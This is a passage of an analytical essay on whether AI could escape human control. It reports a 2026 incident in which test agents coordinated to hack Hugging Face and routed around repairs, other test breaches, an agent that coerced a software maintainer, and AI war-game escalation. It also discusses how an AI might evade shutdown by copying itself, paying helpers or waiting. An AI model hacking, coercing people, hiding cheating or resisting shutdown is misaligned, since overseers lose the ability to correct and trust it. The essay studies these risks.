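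The incident is also relevant to the hope that friendly AIs will protect us from hostile ones. During the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in, including copies of a model that OpenAI had released. Evidently, an AI that comes across others breaking the rules will not always report them. This doesn't show that AI guards can't work, because none of these agents was assigned to guard anything.

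### An ordinary engineering failure?

Many people in computer security read the attack as a failure by OpenAI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a similar case. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and one OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, engineers rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. The managers in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, and the tests resumed.

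The test was also badly set up. According to OpenAI, there were 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had solved before the attack, and some tasks may have no solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. The model rarely gave up, and OpenAI counts the lack of a safe way out among the causes. The attack probably would not have happened if the tasks had been solvable, the isolation had been tighter and someone had been watching.

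All of this is true, and it rebuts the idea that a machine became conscious. It is a weaker answer to the argument about loss of control, which has always been about engineering. In his 2019 exchange with Russell, LeCun trusted clever engineers not to leave out the safeguards. These agents were not superintelligent, but some of the most skilled engineers in the industry gave them impossible tasks, reduced the safeguards and missed the warnings. Russell's side of the exchange looks better after July 2026.

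The attack also differed from an ordinary software fault because agents found a way around the repairs. OpenAI closed the agents' channel in early July, but new agents had opened another by 8 July. Fixing one weakness at a time doesn't remove the models' tendency to look for others. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it promises stricter requirements on how models behave as well as better security. According to CyberScoop's summary, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

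The attack partly supports Hägele and colleagues' prediction that AI failures will resemble industrial accidents. The agents acted on a false belief about the scorer, often had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help, and got in each other's way. One complained that another was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. But a group of agents can apparently be effective even when its members are confused, since several hundred of them kept a joint project going for days and made progress that the investigators doubt any single agent could have made.

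### Other cases in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. Bad set-up therefore explains more of what happened than it did at OpenAI. A model told to attack a practice target may harm real ones without deliberately exceeding its orders if the test exposes it to them. The breaches are still evidence about how well developers contain their tests, because two leading companies independently failed to do so within a few months.

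The UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of the runs. At that rate, a company that gives an agent a thousand tasks should expect unsanctioned actions in about eighty of them, though most of these actions may be trivial.

One incident outside a laboratory resembles the blackmail tests, except that the target was a real person, whereas Kyle was fictional. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. Lynch and colleagues recount that the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The agent tried to coerce him, but it didn't disobey him, because he wasn't its user.

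In late September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models with tools after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

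Pinker expected this kind of restraint, with engineers testing a machine and holding it back when it fails. It also counts, at least on this occasion, against Carlsmith's fear that a company with close rivals would release a system it had doubts about. But Pinker assumed that the testing itself is safe, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

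## Could an AI come to use weapons against orders?

The best-known story of a military AI turning on its operator describes a test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone had to find and destroy missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. The drone scored points for destroying sites and missed out on them when the operator refused permission, so it killed him. After the trainers taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, it destroyed the tower he used to send it orders. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* quotes his remarks.

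The story spread around the world within days. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces the notice. The Air Force complained that reports had taken his remarks out of context, according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*. Hamilton still defended the idea, saying in Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* that the Air Force has never run the experiment and wouldn't "need to in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

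The story is therefore no evidence of how drones behave, but it illustrates the same argument as Russell's coffee robot. The drone kills its operator for the same reason the robot disables its off switch, which is to prevent anyone from stopping it before it finishes its task. When the drone is penalised for killing the operator, it destroys the communications tower instead, just as a robot penalised for touching its off switch would lock the kitchen door to keep people away from the switch.

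The scenario also depends on a careless scoring rule that rewards the drone for destroying a site even if the operator hasn't approved the strike. If only approved strikes earned points, the drone couldn't earn any more after killing the operator. It might then earn more by showing him misleading pictures to get more strikes approved. In either case, the drone would need strategic awareness, which a program that only recognises missile sites doesn't have.

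### Who can order a nuclear launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he doesn't need anyone else's consent. He identifies himself to a military command centre with codes from a card he carries. The centre then sends a short coded message to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers. In a silo's underground control room, two officers check the message against codes in a locked safe, and both have to turn their keys. Software acting without human help would have to forge an order that passed every check, or break into launch equipment that the military keeps off the internet.

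The plot of *WarGames* depends on removing the officers who turn the missile launch keys. In reality, the Soviet Union came closest to doing this with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the final step of the launch to a few officers in a bunker.

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US, Britain and France made such a commitment in 2022. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. The Biden-Xi statement was not a treaty, so neither country has any legal means of holding the other to it.

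In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. In December 2024, Congress added a policy statement to the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

The rule for other weapons is looser. The January 2023 version of a Defense Department directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though most such weapons need approval from senior officials first. "Appropriate" can mean very little judgment about each shot, as when a ship's guns have to hit incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react.

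As of late 2026, the provision in the defence act is the hardest of these rules to undo, because that would take another act of Congress, but it sets no penalty for breaking it. A president can replace a posture review, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. The statement with Xi holds only if Biden's successors choose to honour it.

The US military is under pressure to use more AI, and sooner. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy for speeding up its adoption. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes his promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and a memo about giving three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading models. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons,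 and that the government briefly banned the company. These developments put AI into much of the work that comes before a decision to use force, but they don't give it authority over nuclear weapons.

The promises about human control mostly concern who decides, but that person may be badly informed. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls the nonbinding consensus encouraging but argues that it draws attention away from this problem. AI in the wider system, including conventional sensors and intelligence work, could give leaders false confidence in what they see.

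Nuclear commanders have received false warnings from computers before. In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet strike because a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked directly with the radars and satellites, found nothing and called off the alert within minutes. Even if they had been unable to check, or hadn't thought it necessary, people would still have controlled the weapons in the sense that Biden and Xi meant.

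### What it would take to kill everyone

The scenario's last claim is that machines destroy people, which would be hard even for a machine with access to weapons. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, studied this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They assumed for the sake of argument that an AI was trying to kill everyone, then asked whether it could succeed through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

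Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The world has roughly 12,000 warheads, and people are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all. A nuclear war would probably produce less soot than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die, but the survivors could rebuild the population.

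The RAND researchers took engineered disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought a combination of diseases could come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves when they saw what was happening, because the AI would have to kill them some other way.

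Warming from carbon dioxide would probably leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists climate change among the unlikely routes to extinction, which is right for carbon dioxide but leaves out these gases. An AI would have to keep making them on that scale for years without anyone stopping it.

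An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people, since it would have to go on killing after society collapsed

RAND's conclusion counts against the Armageddon scenario as a forecast. Skynet manages only the first two of these convincingly, and its war leaves many survivors. The study also partly supports Pinker's point that a machine needs factories, energy and human help, although it doesn't show that an AI could never get them. The danger, as The Sociable summarises it, is closer to misuse than to rebellion, because people would have programmed the AI to cause considerable devastation and given it both access to critical systems and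 the power to make decisions.

The first requirement is more doubtful if extinction doesn't have to be quick or deliberate. Vermeer says none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable for a single campaign against people who are resisting. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a machine that kills people as a side effect of using the planet for its own purposes. It wouldn't need to aim at extinction, but it would need far more power over the physical world than any AI has now.

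### Language models as heads of state

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, describes simulated war games in which copies of one language model ran eight invented countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose among 27 kinds of action, from negotiating to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran the games with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Its justification for one nuclear attack was essentially that it had the weapons.

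Those models are now obsolete, and each game was fairly simple. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a more elaborate game for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower in a crisis. It played six games against each of the other two models and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included tests of an alliance, fears of a first strike and threats to the regime's survival. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

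Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers showing their severity. Each turn also carried a small chance that the game would replace a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

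The table gives the share of games in which each model reached four levels of escalation. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is a single appearance.

| | Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations | Use of tactical nuclear weapons or beyond | Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
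| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of the games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which means alerts, posturing and demonstrations, and doesn't count as using the weapons. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. GPT-5.2's original choices were already extreme. It chose a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

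The most worrying result may be how much GPT-5.2 changed when it had a deadline. It went beyond the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game but won 75% of those with a deadline. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious, even passive. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, whose other features may explain some of the difference.

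Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return to where the crisis had started, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats did little to calm the crises, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

However, no model in these games disobeyed anybody. Payne asked the models to play leaders, gave them the arsenals and put nuclear strikes on the list of permitted moves. Nobody in the game had the authority to tell them to stop. To test obedience, a researcher would need to add a superior who orders the model to hold fire, and see whether it looks for a way to fire anyway. The games assume the scenario's claim that an AI would command weapons, and they don't test the claim that it would refuse orders.

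Some of the recklessness also came from the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Models playing that leader then wrote about their unpredictability as a strategic tool. The models also played only against each other, so the games don't show how often people would use nuclear weapons under the same rules. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people. According to Payne's summary, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

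The games are still a useful test of judgement. Armed forces want AI for analysis and advice, and a model that never suggests a concession would give bad advice in a nuclear crisis even if it followed every order. All three models came out by the end of 2025, and researchers are already testing later ones. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also covers proliferation and arms control.

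### When people trusted the machine

In the known military failures of 2026, people believed an AI system or expected too much of one. In the spring, during the US war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

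A special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. Hindustan Times adds that the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. It looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and learned where its contents had come from. They called off the operation before anyone reached the ship.

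One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but China might have responded to a boarding with only a furious protest. The account also rests on four unnamed sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved has given its own version. The same sources say similar errors had happened before. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, they warn that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets.

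Nobody caught the error in Minab, a city in southern Iran, where two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The building had once been part of a military compound. Satellite pictures showed a wall separating it from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but the system he or she used wasn't connected to the main database for preparing targets. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that the military reviewed the building again in later years without updating that database.

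AI was involved in the strike through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from many military and intelligence sources and speeds up work on possible targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing a target list from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected the system to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it didn't. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. None of the specialists who assess the danger to civilians had reviewed the site, and the Pentagon had cut their numbers.

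Almost all of this comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's internal investigation to Bloomberg. They blamed a series of preventable lapses, including faulty intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. By mid-October 2026 the Pentagon had not released the report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times reported plans to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest.

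The only public official findings come from a UN-backed fact-finding mission. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. That finding concerns the strike's legality and doesn't establish how much AI contributed to it.

There is no evidence that Maven chose the target independently. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But it later added tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, so software could apparently have done some of the checks that staff wrongly thought it was doing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* quotes Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, as saying that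 a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence.

The sceptics are right that these cases look nothing like *Terminator*. Nobody lost the ability to stop the machine. People decided to strike the school and to stop the boarding, so requiring a human decision would not have prevented the strike. Wiener warned that people may not learn in time that they should step in, and his warning fits these cases better than anything in the films does.

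The ship case also suggests how an AI might get people to use weapons without disobeying an order to hold fire. As far as anyone knows, the chatbot wasn't trying to provoke China, but an AI that was could have written the same report. It wouldn't have needed missile codes if the person reading the report trusted it. Closer checking caught a simple mistake in this case, but it might not catch an AI that was trying to mislead people and could alter the records they would check, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to do on a small scale.

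### Whether losing control takes weapons

The loss-of-control argument doesn't require an AI to use weapons, since Carlsmith allowed for an AI that gains most of its power peacefully. People could also lose the ability to correct AI by coming to depend on it.

RAND's study is therefore a good answer to the Armageddon scenario but only a partial answer to people who worry about control. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that RAND has the order of events wrong. An AI that already had lasting control could take its time, and it would not need a weapon that reached everybody at once. Governments have carried out genocides with quite simple technology once their victims were in their power. This is a sound reply about what could happen after a takeover, but it assumes the takeover has happened, and the obstacles RAND describes matter most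 before then. An AI that still depends on people for electricity and repairs would lose both if it killed them, and it couldn't easily survive a war with them either.

An AI with weapons would be harder to bring back under control. If copies of an AI were running in data centres that their owners could no longer manage, a government might have to cut the power or send in troops. LeCun was relying on something like this when he said a disobedient machine would still be vulnerable to physical attack. His safeguard is much weaker if the same AI runs the air defences, or writes the reports the government uses to choose which data centres to attack.

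## Could people lose control for good?

An AI would need power as well as intelligence for people to lose control of it permanently. Power is the ability to change what happens in the world, and it depends on electricity, money, equipment and people's cooperation. An ordinary doctor can usually cure a bacterial infection that Isaac Newton could not have, because thousands of other people discovered, tested and manufactured antibiotics.

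The sceptics' best argument is that people control nearly everything an AI would need. The leading models run on specialised chips in buildings that people power, cool, guard and repair. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. An AI that drove these people away would soon stop running, and it couldn't easily replace them. As Pinker argued, a faster processor doesn't make experiments finish sooner. Even if an AI designed robots to do the repairs, it would have to wait for people to build a factory to make them.

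### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world while people remained in charge. They complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have confused the debate, and they use capability and power instead (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do when given a task, and power is what it can change in the world.

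People have roughly the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but far more power, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and tools. On this view AI is another tool, so it may add more to people's power than to its own. They expect people to spend a growing share of their work directing and controlling AI. They also think people can control AI in many ways besides giving it the right goals, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and limiting each system to the permissions its job requires.

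Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hand power to AI slowly. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains their reasoning with an example. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting many law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, because hospitals and regulators want proof first. An AI would have to do well at minor decisions before anyone trusted it with major ones. In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

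They have kept to this view since. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In a companion piece the next month, which 4o4 AI's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises, they called it "strange" that one product would change anyone's mind about the future of AI. They deserve some credit for saying so, since people were apparently changing their minds in their favour. They planned to finish a book on the subject in late 2026.

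The distinction between capability and power is a good answer to anyone who treats intelligence as a kind of magic, but Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe power that people choose to hand over. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to enter its servers and got in because they were good at hacking. Hacking skill can give an AI power directly, and persuasion may too. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI is protected from its bad medical advice, but an agent could still break into the hospital's network.

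The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also rightly objects that AI could have a gradual impact and still not be a normal tool. A slow change gives people more time to react, but they still have to notice what is happening and agree on what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that their own essay sets out a worldview and doesn't try to answer every argument about superintelligence. They also reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly. If they are wrong about that, much of their reassurance about timing no longer holds.

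### Why pulling the plug might not work

Worried researchers have three main replies to the point about electricity and technicians.

An AI could run in many places at once. A trained model is a very large file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run it. Companies already run copies of their models in data centres around the world, so shutting a model down everywhere would take many people acting together. This argument is weaker for a model that has escaped, because ordinary office computers can't run the leading models, and the owners of computers that can will probably notice someone else using them.

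An AI could also pay or persuade people to help it. With money, it could rent computers and hire technicians who didn't know who their employer was. A few willing helpers in different countries might be enough to keep some copies running. Christiano adds that it could disrupt people's attempts to coordinate a shutdown, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

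Third, the AI could wait. If it made trouble today, people would switch it off. If it behaved well for ten years, it might by then be running the electricity grid, and the people in charge would hesitate to switch it off because that would cause blackouts. This possibility is the most worrying, but it also assumes the most. The AI would need a goal that lasted for years and survived many rounds of retraining, and all its copies would have to keep that goal hidden. Hägele and colleagues found that the models of 2025 became less consistent the longer they worked, which is some evidence against this kind of patience.

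Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who used to worry about AI doom, thinks people would win anyway. In Liron Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he says we could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects smaller disasters to come first and give people chances to respond. Shapira asks who would press the stop button, since he can't see anybody at the AI companies who has one. Korman answers that another company could raise the alarm and that, as a last resort, Donald Trump could order drone strikes on the data centre.

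Korman is probably right about a single data centre, but the answer gets less convincing as the number of data centres grows. It also depends on somebody finding out in time. At OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other messages for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the managers in charge did not know.

### How close present systems are

The International AI Safety Report, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of some of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but judged them too weak to enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), which also finds no consensus among experts.

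This is the most careful collective judgement available, but the report came out in February 2026 and AI has changed a good deal since then, most clearly in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and would take a human expert many hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps.

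However, the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company may have good defenders and another AI helping them. The test shows that a model can carry out a long series of steps to attack a weak target, but it doesn't measure the separate skill of keeping control of the network while people try to take it back.

According to The Korea Times, Dario Amodei warned on 12 September that large groups of AI agents might be able to seize the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent longer on safeguards. This was part of his case for slowing down. The claim is hard to assess because the internet is not a single thing that can be taken over. It could mean that agents break into a large share of the world's computers. Criminals have done that for decades with much simpler programs, and people have cleaned up afterwards.

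Agents might be harder to remove than ordinary malicious software because they could change their methods in response, as the agents did at OpenAI. But they would still need powerful chips to run, and those are in relatively few places. The owners could disconnect the chips, though this would do great damage if banks and hospitals needed the same data centres. Some observers also pointed out that people had disabled safeguards before the summer's attacks, so the attacks may exaggerate what agents could do against a careful company. Amodei's warning is plausible as a forecast of a very expensive emergency, but a permanent loss of control would take several more steps.

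### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano went further in November, when he opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He called this his most important sentence. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, and later became head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors.

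By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Any individual, including Donald Trump, would have as little chance of stopping them as one person has of stopping the US military. He thinks many people might well die during or soon after a takeover, but he considers it a disaster even if nobody does.

His argument has two parts, and the first concerns models' goals. Current training produces models that try to get high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

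The second part of the argument is that AI is improving quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably, and he put the figure at about 40% now. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. Machine-learning research is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but companies are spending far more to automate it. If they succeed, each improvement will help produce the next, and he thinks the result could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

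Narayanan and Kapoor say that benchmarks predict economic usefulness poorly. That is a fair objection to benchmarks made of exam questions, but it is weaker when the benchmark tasks are paid freelance work.

Christiano has given several probabilities in recent months, under different conditions:

| Source | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement, September | One year | All things considered | 4% |
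| Written statement, September | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| Podcast, November | One year | None stated | More like 10% than 1% |
| Podcast, November | One year | Developers go full speed ahead without precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Lecture, November | None stated | Everyone builds AI as fast and as easily as possible | Something like a coin flip |

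The September figures come from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), where he calls them subjective beliefs and says they are not based on a precise model. His tone became much more urgent in November, but the numbers may have changed less than the headlines suggest. 4% is already four times 1%, and 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The coin flip applies to a policy he hopes nobody will follow, although he thinks the risk is still exceptionally high under realistic policies.

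Outsiders can't check some of Christiano's best evidence. He said that three researchers from METR had spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data about the pace of progress and had reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. In an older interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as relatively modest, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano now says that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. That gives some reason to take his new forecast seriously, though someone who has just been surprised can also overcorrect.

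Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, mostly agrees with Christiano but expects many people to doubt that an incident like the Hugging Face attack could lead to one that grows until nobody can undo it. An AI that broke into the system that scores it might take its high score and not try to control anything else. It might also judge that going further was too risky, or people might catch it while they could still repair the damage. Mowshowitz thinks a sufficiently hard task could still lead an AI to seize the scoring system, then the company, and then more, to protect what it had already taken. This argument again relies on instrumental convergence, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an AI.

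Other critics question the motives behind the argument or its conclusion. Infobae reports Gizmodo's point that AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. Some readers of the September statement instead suspected that a director of OpenAI's nonprofit could no longer speak frankly about AI companies, but the lectures make that harder to believe. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he sees no credible scenario for human extinction in the near term, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*. Christiano could agree and still be right about control, since the takeover he describes doesn't require extinction.

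### Losing power without a rebellion

Christiano had described a slower route in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay. Computers learn best when somebody can measure success. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to train one to persuade you than to help you find out what is true. As AI gets better, society becomes extremely good at hitting the targets it can measure. The police, companies and politicians all report excellent results, while the things that people cared about slowly get worse. Eventually people can't steer, because the information they would need has also come through systems that aim to satisfy them. (The essay's second half is closer to the lectures, with systems that learn to seek influence and stop cooperating at a moment of crisis.)

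*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, generalises this. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. If AI can fill people's roles more cheaply, the pressure to serve people weakens, and society may keep growing while people have less and less influence over it. David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, discussed the idea on a Future of Life Institute podcast titled *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*.

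**The economy.** A delivery company could effectively lose control of its business to AI without anyone making a foolish decision. First it lets an AI plan its routes, which saves fuel. The next year the AI also sets prices, because demand changes by the minute, and then it negotiates with suppliers, whose own AIs answer at once. The company stops replacing the planners who retire. After ten years, a rival that kept its planners has gone bankrupt. A manager can still overrule the AI, but nobody remembers how the routes used to work, and the company usually loses money when she does.

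Workers across a whole economy would lose much of their income and their ability to strike. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If most income went to the owners of machines, companies would increasingly serve those owners and each other. The economy could then grow quickly by producing chips and power stations for businesses that employ almost nobody.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and co-authors point to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on them for money. A state that lived on taxes from automated companies might be in a similar position. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, but an automated police force might not refuse. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed.

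But there are respectable reasons for each step towards such a state. An AI can decide benefit claims in minutes and make fewer mistakes than a tired official. It can find tax fraud that auditors miss. A government that kept people involved in every military decision would worry about an enemy that didn't. In the older interview, Christiano expected economic and military competition to continue, with AI systems doing more and more of it, until it was hardly worth a person's time to try to make money or fight a war.

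**Culture.** Until recently, only people could create and spread songs, jokes, religions and political ideas, so ideas that were disastrous for their believers tended not to last. AI can now write, recommend and discuss them too. A newspaper that uses it saves money, and a lonely person who talks to it gets company. Over time, though, people may get most of their ideas, including about how much more to hand over to AI, from systems that companies have tuned to hold their attention.

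The three changes reinforce each other. Automated companies can pay for lobbying and advertising, a government that depends on those companies will write laws to suit them, and people who hear mostly from AI may not object. Early faults needn't stop the process, because companies can fix them one at a time. Cold Takes, a newsletter, describes customer-service AIs that give false information about products. The company penalises false statements, and the AIs start refusing to answer valid questions. The company can correct that too, and each correction makes further reliance on AI look safer.

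Even the sceptics expect people to delegate a lot to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to make most of the decisions that chief executives such as Apple's Tim Cook make now. Its author wonders what people would have left to do, but worries about having misunderstood the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people would supervise the AI. That is a good answer as long as the supervisors understand the decisions well enough to disagree with them.

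### Whether owners and voters could take it back

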